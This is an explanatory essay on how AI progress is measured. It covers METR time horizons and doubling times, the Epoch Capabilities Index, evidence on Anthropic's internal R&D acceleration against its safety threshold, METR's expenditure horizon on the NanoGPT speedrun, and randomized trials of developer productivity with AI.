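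Other measures partly support a speed-up. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none in WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming in which models cannot use external tools. Epoch suggests one possible reason is that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. It also notes that the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

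The evidence for fast growth since 2024 is therefore good, but the contrast with earlier years is less certain and hard to check without SWAA. The HCAST contributor tried a reanalysis using only fully private tasks and had to leave out GPT-2, GPT-3 and a version of GPT-3.5 because none of them had passed any of those tasks.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with a new set of tasks called TH2. In this update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assess public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. In the second half of the title, they describe these abilities as "getting harder to measure". They use an index called MCI as well as time horizons.

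Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, and the update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Adding longer tasks would address the shortage at the top of the range, but timing people on them is expensive. At $80 an hour, three successful attempts at a 100-hour task would cost $24,000, not counting attempts by people who gave up. METR therefore has a strong reason to estimate the times for long tasks instead of measuring them, and any systematic error in those estimates carries over into the horizons. New tasks alone can also change the trend, as they did in Time Horizon 1.1, so part of the difference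 between the 3.6-month figure and earlier ones may come from the change of suite.

The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, where models did much worse. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored, finding none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

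Both tasks resemble parts of a researcher's job that the earlier suite left out. Their results show that a model can have a long horizon on checkable work and still have poor judgement, but they are little help in estimating the rate of progress. A score of zero doesn't show whether the designs were nearly useful or hopeless, which is known as a floor effect. It would also help to know how often METR's staff would find an outside human expert's design useful. Judgement could be improving more slowly than the horizon suggests, because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, is harder to apply to work that depends on judgement. METR would need repeated measurements to find out.

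### Which doubling time

METR's published doubling times range from about seven months to less than three. Most of the differences come from the period and the tasks.

| Doubling time | Models | Tasks | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to April 2025 | First suite | 3.4-fold |
| 196 days | 2019 to November 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1, with old values before 2023 | 3.6-fold |
| 131 days | 2023 to November 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 7-fold |
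| 89 days | 2024 to November 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 17-fold |
| 3.6 months | Update of November 2026 | Includes TH2 | 10-fold |

Newsroom America says METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original paper's long-run figure was about seven months, and four months is closer to the 131 days METR later calculated for models released since 2023.

The choice of starting year accounts for much of the gap between 131 and 89 days. On the new suite, the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 have almost the same horizon, so a trend line that starts in 2023 includes a flat stretch that one starting in 2024 leaves out. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend from 2023 but none for the trend from 2024. When a trend is based on fewer models over less time, an unusually good year can easily look like a lasting change.

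*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, describes the new pace as tenfold growth per year. That is a doubling time of 110 days, which falls between METR's two recent estimates and almost exactly matches the 3.6 months in the November update. A doubling time of around four months seems the safest summary of recent progress on METR's kind of task. OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks imply a similar figure of five months. The 89-day figure may be right, but it is the most sensitive to a few models near the top of the range.

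### Testing the original forecast

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 60 minutes in February 2025. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the best model would have reached about 3.6 hours by March 2026. That month, METR measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Even the lower end of its interval, 8.5 hours, is more than twice the forecast, and a model on the seven-month trend would not have reached it until about December 2026.

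The original paper also mentioned a faster rate, a doubling every three and a half months, based on models from 2024 alone. Kwa and colleagues had good reasons to be cautious about a trend through so few models, but it would have given a forecast of 13 hours for March 2026, which fits Mythos Preview much better than the forecast from the longer record.

Growth over the intervening period looked roughly exponential, as forecast, but the forecast got the rate wrong. One of the original paper's main authors says in METR (2026) that horizons increased about sixfold in the nine months after publication, which implies a doubling every three and a half months. The author still thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

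Almost any smoothly rising quantity looks exponential over a short enough period, so a claim that growth is exponential helps a forecaster only if the rate stays constant or changes in a known way. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about 130 hours two years later, while a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 1,200, a ninefold difference. Forecasts of when the horizon will reach a working month of 167 hours differ less, with April 2027 at the faster rate and May 2028 at the slower one. The trend is therefore more useful for roughly estimating when models will pass a milestone than for predicting how long their tasks will be on a particular date.

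The rate may change again. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent speed to rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training makes up a large share of total computing costs and spending on it can no longer grow so much faster than the rest.

METR, by contrast, estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that using AI in research caused about 80% of the acceleration. It also warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted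 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the faster pace.

Forecasters nevertheless responded quickly, and one uncertain estimate of the current rate moved one group's forecast by more than a year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when AI systems will be so good at research that a company would rather keep them than its human researchers. In August, the group's most bullish member gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Five days after METR published its assessment, every member expected it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress down.

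Forecasts of the horizon itself have been both too high and too low. Naam recalls that in the AI 2027 scenario, which the same group published in 2025, models could complete software tasks several months long by late 2026. The longest horizon METR's suite can measure with any confidence is 16 hours, about a tenth of a working month.

In January 2026, when the record stood at about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of more than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours, but she raised her forecast in case the recent acceleration was real. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at 12 hours. The task suite is nearly saturated, so Cotra (2026) doesn't take that number literally, but she concludes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast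 was much too low.

Her median of 24 hours is also above 16 hours, the point at which METR stops trusting its results. METR can only check the forecast by measuring models on longer tasks, and the same model may have a different horizon on those tasks.

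## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

METR could place unrelated tasks on one scale because it knew how long people take to do them. Most benchmarks don't include these times, but researchers can still estimate the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty from the scores alone. The method comes from games, where a player's rating depends on results against other rated players.

### Ratings from wins and losses

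The Bradley-Terry model gives every player a strength and predicts results from the ratio between strengths:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A player with a strength of 3 beats one with a strength of 1 in 75% of games, which is odds of 3 to 1. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds against every opponent, and a player with zero strength always loses. Elo ratings, which chess players use, put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale:

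P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are rated 1,200 and 1,100 or 2,800 and 2,700. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change none of these predictions, so an Elo rating has no true zero. Each game changes the players' ratings according to the result. If the largest possible change is 20 points, a player with a 64% chance of winning gains 7 points for a win and loses 13 for a defeat.

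These ratings suit chess because skill at chess is almost entirely the ability to win, and there are enough games to check the formula. Chess ratings were originally based on a normal distribution of performances, but organisers switched to the logistic curve because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted.

The ratings work less well for the strongest chess programs, which make so few mistakes that most of their games would end in draws. A draw counts as half a win, so if the better program wins 2% of games and draws the rest, its lead is only 7 points. Organisers therefore start games from positions that favour one side. If the better program then wins 20% and draws the rest, its lead grows to 70 points, although neither program has changed. The ratings also can't measure the gap between a program and a human who never scores against it, because no finite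 lead predicts a 100% chance of winning.

Chatbot ratings often come from users who see two answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. The rating gap between two models depends on what people ask. Suppose users can't tell the answers apart on 80% of questions and prefer the better model's answer 90% of the time on the other, harder 20%. The better model wins 58% of the votes, a lead of 56 rating points. On the harder questions alone, its lead would be 382 points. The votes also measure what users like, and a pleasant answer can beat a correct one if the user can't check either.

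### Benchmarks as opponents

Item response theory treats a test question as an opponent, which a model beats by answering correctly. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer follows the logistic curve from the earlier examples. That curve is the Elo formula in different units, with one unit of ability equal to about 174 Elo points. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every question. But some questions separate strong and weak test-takers more sharply than others, so most versions also give each question a slope. A unit of ability then has a larger effect on some questions than on others. With a slope of 2, for example, it multiplies the odds by 7.4.

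The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published in December 2025, gives the formula:

score = logistic(α × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, and one with a wide range of difficulty has a shallow slope.

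Suppose model P scores 27% on a benchmark and model Q scores 88%. If the slope is 1, P is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and Q is two units above it, so the models are three units apart. If the slope is 2, the same scores put them only 1.5 units apart.

Suppose that Q scores 27% on a second, harder benchmark and a newer model, R, scores 50%. If the second benchmark also has a slope of 1, its difficulty is one unit above Q's capability and equal to R's. R is therefore one unit above Q and four above P, although P and R were never tested on the same benchmark. If no model had been tested on both benchmarks, R could be anywhere relative to P. One shared model is enough only if the second benchmark's slope is known. Otherwise, researchers need at least two shared models of different capability to work out both its difficulty and its slope.

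The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A program then adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores matched the real ones as closely as possible, with a small penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI points out that this method takes few resources, because it reuses existing results and needs no votes from users.

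The formula doesn't determine where zero falls or how large a unit is. Predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes are halved. The paper therefore gives WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4 has 1.60, so GPT-5's number is 66% higher. If Epoch added 10 to every capability and difficulty, GPT-5's number would be only 9% higher. Comparisons between differences would not change. The gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would still be about five times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

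### A straight line with a bend in 2024

The capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend was roughly linear even though the fit did not use release dates or training compute.

To give the unit some meaning, the researchers compared it with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the others. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, more than most single benchmarks did. The fitted formula is

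time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The table compares its results with METR's estimates from the first task suite.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
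| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so linear growth on Epoch's chart corresponds to exponential growth on METR's. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every four months. Even a 0.1-unit error in capability changes the horizon by 45%. The conversion is less reliable still for models beyond the range that METR has measured.

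The researchers also looked for a change in the speed of progress. The best-fitting break was in April 2024, with progress of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. That 1.95-fold increase was just below the twofold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration. In simulations where progress suddenly doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two to three months. But in simulations with no change, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. The researchers recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

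The most likely cause of the bend is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI later compared several trend shapes, including separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Separate lines allow for a one-off jump as well as a change of speed. The distinction matters for forecasts because a jump doesn't repeat every year.

The researchers were surprised to find that the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users had found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. They suggested that people noticed the later gain less because many other models came out in between. They also warned that the estimates for early models rest on few scores. Epoch's public index now starts in 2023, which leaves out GPT-3. The index may also not have equal steps over such a long range, in which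 case the comparison means little.

### Are the steps equal?

In its FAQ, Epoch accepts that the things people care about may not rise in proportion to its index. But Epoch interprets a steady rise in the index as steady progress in capability, or at least in how impressive the models are. It interprets a change in the trend as a change in the speed of progress.

There are some reasons to read the index this way. Epoch expects scores on a benchmark of suitable difficulty to rise roughly in proportion to capability, and the index extends that rule across many benchmarks. Capability on this scale also rises roughly linearly with the logarithms of training compute and METR's time horizon. These regularities make the index useful for forecasting, but they don't show that its steps are equal, because two scales with unequal steps could still have a straight-line relationship with each other.

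The choice of curve shows why. The paper compares the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%. A rise from 73 to 95% represents twice as much progress as a rise from 50 to 73% on the logistic curve, but almost the same amount on the straight line. Both fit the scores almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868. Chess had enough games to show which curve predicted upsets better, but AI benchmarks have too few reliable results near 0 and 100% to show which curve is better.

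The choice of curve probably has little effect on the overall trend, because a model near the ceiling of one benchmark is usually in the middle range of another, where the curves nearly agree. The choice matters more for the gap between two neighbouring models. But the trend depends on assuming that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and slope. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, for example, a rise from 12 to 27% always counts as the same progress as one from 88 to 95%. If researchers drop this assumption and require only that better models tend to score higher, they can still rank the models but can't measure the distances between them.

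Selecting benchmarks with equal slopes would instead allow the use of the Rasch model. Its units would be better defined, because a one-unit increase would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every test. But they would still be units of success at answering test questions, and nobody knows how to convert those into units of, say, mathematical ability.

A change in the mix of benchmarks can also look like a change in the speed of progress. Test makers try to distinguish between current models, and since 2024 they have released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Suppose ability rises by two units a year in coding and by one unit in everything else. If coding's weight in an index grew from a quarter to three quarters, the index would go from rising 1.25 units a year to rising 1.75. Progress would appear to accelerate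 even though the models improved at the same rates throughout.

One reanalysis of Epoch's data found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The newer tests may have steeper slopes because they measure the skills on which recent models differ most. The difference could also arise because most models in the data are recent and score near the ceiling of the older tests, where slopes are hard to estimate. METR's time horizons are only partly independent support for the 2024 acceleration, because the join between METR's short and long tasks may have produced a similar bend in the trend.

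A single number also hides differences between companies' models. In the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models worse. Epoch's Greg Burnham called this second dimension "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weaker vision and mathematics. An index with more coding tests would favour Anthropic's Claude models.

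The weights are partly arbitrary too. The index uses each benchmark's average score because results on individual questions are often unavailable. If Epoch split a benchmark into two equally difficult halves and entered them separately, the benchmark would count about twice as much, with no change in any model's answers. Using results on individual questions would largely solve this problem, and the paper recommends collecting them.

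Schools face a similar difficulty when they link tests for different ages. A test for eight-year-olds shares few questions with one for fourteen-year-olds, so psychologists connect them through tests for the years in between. Children's progress appears to speed up with age under some methods and slow down under others, and the answers give little evidence of which is right. School tests have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of pupils, whereas Epoch has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

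Unequal steps would also affect other estimates based on the index. Epoch calculates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. It measures how much capability increases with additional compute in three families of Meta's Llama models, then applies the average to frontier models. If a unit represents a different amount of capability at the frontier, the estimate is wrong. Even without this problem, the estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to a 50-fold reduction each year.

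### Anthropic's twofold threshold

A ratio between two speeds doesn't depend on where the scale starts or how large its unit is, but it does require each step on the scale to represent the same amount of progress. Anthropic's safety policy uses such a ratio to set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors). By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

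METR spent 11 weeks examining whether Anthropic had reached this point and published its report on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR included three unreleased models that were better than any public one. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's own earlier estimate was about 1.7, and the newest internal models raised it.

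The estimate of 1.9 assumes that a point on the index represents as much progress in 2026 as it did before. If a point at the top of the scale were worth a fifth less than one lower down, progress would have been only about 1.5 times as fast. 80,000 Hours reports that METR tried other statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out certain models, and that almost every version still gave a figure of around two. One odd test or model therefore probably didn't produce the result. But these checks can't rule out a bias that most of the tests share, such as a focus on work that is easy to grade.

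In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Anthropic's index correlates well with METR's time horizons and suggests that both may be weighted toward coding tasks. If so, the correlation doesn't show whether progress in other skills has also sped up. METR found that Anthropic's scores in mathematics had not accelerated much.

The philosopher Toby Ord offered another explanation for the steeper line. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump, he estimated that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. According to dprkay, some of the internal models are probably different versions of models already on the chart,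 so they may add less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

The two explanations give similar results for the past year but different forecasts. On METR's chart, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, the index should gain another 29 points next year. If it is 1.4 times as fast, about 21 points of the past year's gain came from ordinary progress and 8 from a jump, and the index should gain about 21 points next year unless there is another jump. Results from a few more models could help show which explanation is right.

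METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow at a steady average rate while one model gets an unusually large share of it.

Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to find fault with the result but was convinced after checking it against public data.

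None of these estimates is precise enough for a threshold of exactly two. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, which is below two but too close to it to be reassuring. The result also depends on whether the policy counts the whole acceleration or only the part that AI caused. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, as METR guessed, a total of 1.9 falls to about 1.7. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market launch that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company can use such judgements as well as the index, which seems wiser than waiting for an estimate to reach two.

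### The evidence outsiders can't check

Besides the index, METR relied on data about training compute, algorithms, staffing and spending on AI agents, and on interviews with about 15 key employees. The timing was also consistent with AI speeding up research, because the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

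Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This could be consistent with a twofold acceleration. If half the time on a research project goes into people's own work and half into waiting for experiments, making people's own work 12 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast.

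But the figure of 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, which METR considers hard to interpret. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier evidence that people judge such effects poorly. METR also said in that review that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it, a possibility that the November study examined.

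Anthropic's redactions limit how far outsiders can check this evidence. The company could redact anything that wasn't public, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them, and it lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, even for the researchers who saw it.

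Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give other companies a roadmap. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders to debate the index, which was not METR's main evidence. METR says the redacted material made it take the twofold figure more seriously, so readers have to trust its judgement on the most important part of the case. An estimate from independent researchers with access to the data is still better evidence than a company's own claim.

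### Indices and human time together

Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues used METR's index, MCI, alongside time horizons in their update on public models. They describe how they model MCI in an appendix, separate from their methods for estimating task difficulty and checking time horizons. The two kinds of measure can complement each other, because a capability index can in principle estimate the difficulty of long tasks without measuring how long each takes a human, while a time horizon has the more meaningful unit. If MCI and the time horizon sped up or slowed down at different times, that would suggest that at least one of them reflects its choice of tasks or its statistical assumptions.

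Nguyen and Fithian combined the two approaches more directly. They used item response theory to estimate how difficult METR's tasks are for AI, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. On a logarithmic time axis, the curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2. Their time horizons were also better than METR's method at predicting results left out of the fitting.

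This may explain part of the acceleration in 2024. On METR's first suite, the leading models' horizons rose from less than 10 minutes at the start of that year to 39 minutes for o1 at the end. If models' ability had improved at a steady rate, they would have passed through this flat stretch quickly, and their horizons would have grown unusually fast. The flat stretch can't explain the rapid growth since then, because horizons are now far above 30 minutes.

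## Money, working speed and finished jobs as units

A capability index can rise steadily for years without anyone knowing what one point means in practice. Researchers have therefore tried measuring AI progress in dollars, working hours and completed jobs, which people already understand. These units make individual results easier to interpret, but they haven't yet produced a trend as regular as the time horizon's.

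### The budget at which people become the better buy

In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and human labour buy the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure suits work that can always be improved further, such as making a program faster. It uses the size of the improvement, whereas METR's time horizon uses only whether a model passed each task.

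METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The rules fix the hardware and the log loss the model has to reach, and contestants change the training method. From May 2024 to April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

To find the crossing point, METR needs a curve for people and one for the agent. The curve for people is a straight line, because METR estimates that each 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 of labour. For the agent's curve, METR tracks spending and speed over a long run. Suppose an agent reaches a 1% speed-up after spending $500, but only 1.2% after spending $3,000. People would reach 0.2% for $500 and 1.2% for $3,000, so the curves cross at $3,000, which is the agent's expenditure horizon.

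The agent's curve flattens because the agent runs out of improvements it can find. METR compares this to picking apples. Someone who can reach only the low branches fills a basket quickly and then has to stop, and a second picker of the same height would not help.

METR gave six models one run each, starting from record 78, which trains the model in 85.56 seconds. A run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including the computing time for experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of most bills. Training times vary by chance, so METR repeated every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in these repeats, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

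Opus 4.8 did best, with a real speed-up of about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a 4% speed-up. The contest's maintainer would have accepted the changes behind about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Other changes were too brittle, such as stopping the training as soon as the loss first reached the target.

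### What one per cent costs a person

The $2,500 figure is very uncertain. METR interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% speed-up. It also used an AI model to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions, and raised those estimates by 58% because they were lower than the contributors' own estimates. Both methods gave about 15 hours of work per 1% speed-up, and METR valued each hour at $150.

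The estimates leave out a lot of work. One contributor spent about 500 hours in a year thinking and talking about the contest, or about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records. That is more than the 24 hours of direct work that the two contributors reported on average. METR also leaves out the research behind ideas that contestants took from published papers. It estimates that an original idea takes about eight times as much effort per 1% improvement as a borrowed one.

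METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher human cost.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. METR says the models stay in roughly the same order, but the two models swap places in the first row. The $14,400 value is also more than METR planned to spend on a run, so it depends on how the curve would continue beyond the tested range.

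As METR argues, the speed-up at the crossing point is steadier than the dollar figures, but only if human labour is expensive. It is 1.3% in the second row and 1.4% in the third, but 0.12% in the first. For this contest, "Opus 4.8 can find about 1.5%" is therefore a more reliable result than any of the dollar figures.

Six runs on one problem also can't establish a trend, and adding comparable runs will be hard. When METR started agents from an older record, the agents already knew some of the improvements people had made since. Starting from a very recent record is also a problem, because agents have already found some of the easy improvements. Four of the first 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person, according to METR (2026). Each new generation of models may therefore need a new starting point, which changes the test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that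 the study was already missing Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

The crossing point may also disappear, because an agent that finds improvements more cheaply than people at every budget has no expenditure horizon. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives some evidence that this is close to happening on small research problems. Models and human experts designed experiments for eight AI research tasks, and the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts, at an average cost of $282 a run compared with $9,123 for the experts.

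Jaffe and Sherburn's main unit is computing time. A model has a multiplier of 2 if it reaches a score in 20 hours on a GPU (the type of chip used for AI training) and an expert needs 40. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since. But when they compared the models' final scores with the experts', ignoring computing time, they found a doubling every 14.6 months and no significant acceleration.

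Both trends come from the same runs, but they can differ because progress on such tasks slows as a run goes on. If each doubling of computing time adds one point to a score, a model that is two points better needs only a quarter of the time to match the other model's score. A modest gain in quality then looks like a large gain in efficiency. GPU hours have a true zero and a clear meaning, but researchers still have to choose whether to measure how good the result is or how quickly the model reaches it.

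### Timing developers with and without AI

A more direct approach is to measure how much faster people work when they can use AI. METR did this with 16 developers of large open-source projects in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

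Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. Defining the tasks first matters because AI can produce longer code or split a job into more pieces, which raises counts of lines or contributions even if no more work gets done. The developers completed 246 tasks. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

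They took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39%. They had expected to need 24% less time, and afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20%. For a task that takes two hours without AI, this means they needed 2 hours 23 minutes with it but thought they had needed 1 hour 36 minutes. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

The result applies to experts working on code they knew very well, and Becker and colleagues warn against extending it to other settings or later models. Random assignment makes it good evidence for that setting, though the study had only 16 participants.

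METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in working time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Members of that group who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
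| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The last two intervals include zero, and METR doesn't trust the estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had chosen not to submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

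As an extreme example, suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Other problems arose after random assignment. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than it measured, but its data are weak evidence for how much larger. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, which will make this kind of trial less reliable.

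METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by giving every participant AI and randomly assigning which model they get. In the pilot, participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains a model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

This doesn't show how fast people would have been without AI, and it covers only one task that is easy to score. But a series of such comparisons could be multiplied together. If the next model made people 1.5 times as fast as they were with Fable 5 on the same task, they would be 2.7 times as fast as with Opus 4.6. This method would have a meaningful unit, and nobody would have to work without AI. It would stop being useful once people could do the task so quickly that there was little time left to save.

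### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Surveys asking people how much AI helps them are much cheaper than trials, and they are the most common evidence on developers' productivity. But *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, a study of Microsoft's developers, cautions that what people report may not match what they ship. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI had helped them by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the work.

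People who estimate how much AI speeds up their work have no direct comparison, because they do each task once, with AI or without, and have to imagine the other case. They may also choose different work when they have AI. Suppose a researcher spends four hours on the main project, where AI doesn't help, and one hour using AI to build a chart that would have taken 11 hours by hand. Without AI the same work would have taken 15 hours instead of five, so the researcher can truthfully report a threefold speed-up. But if the chart wasn't worth much, the day's work is hardly more valuable than it would have been without AI.

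METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Two of the questions about value should have given roughly the same answer but didn't. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

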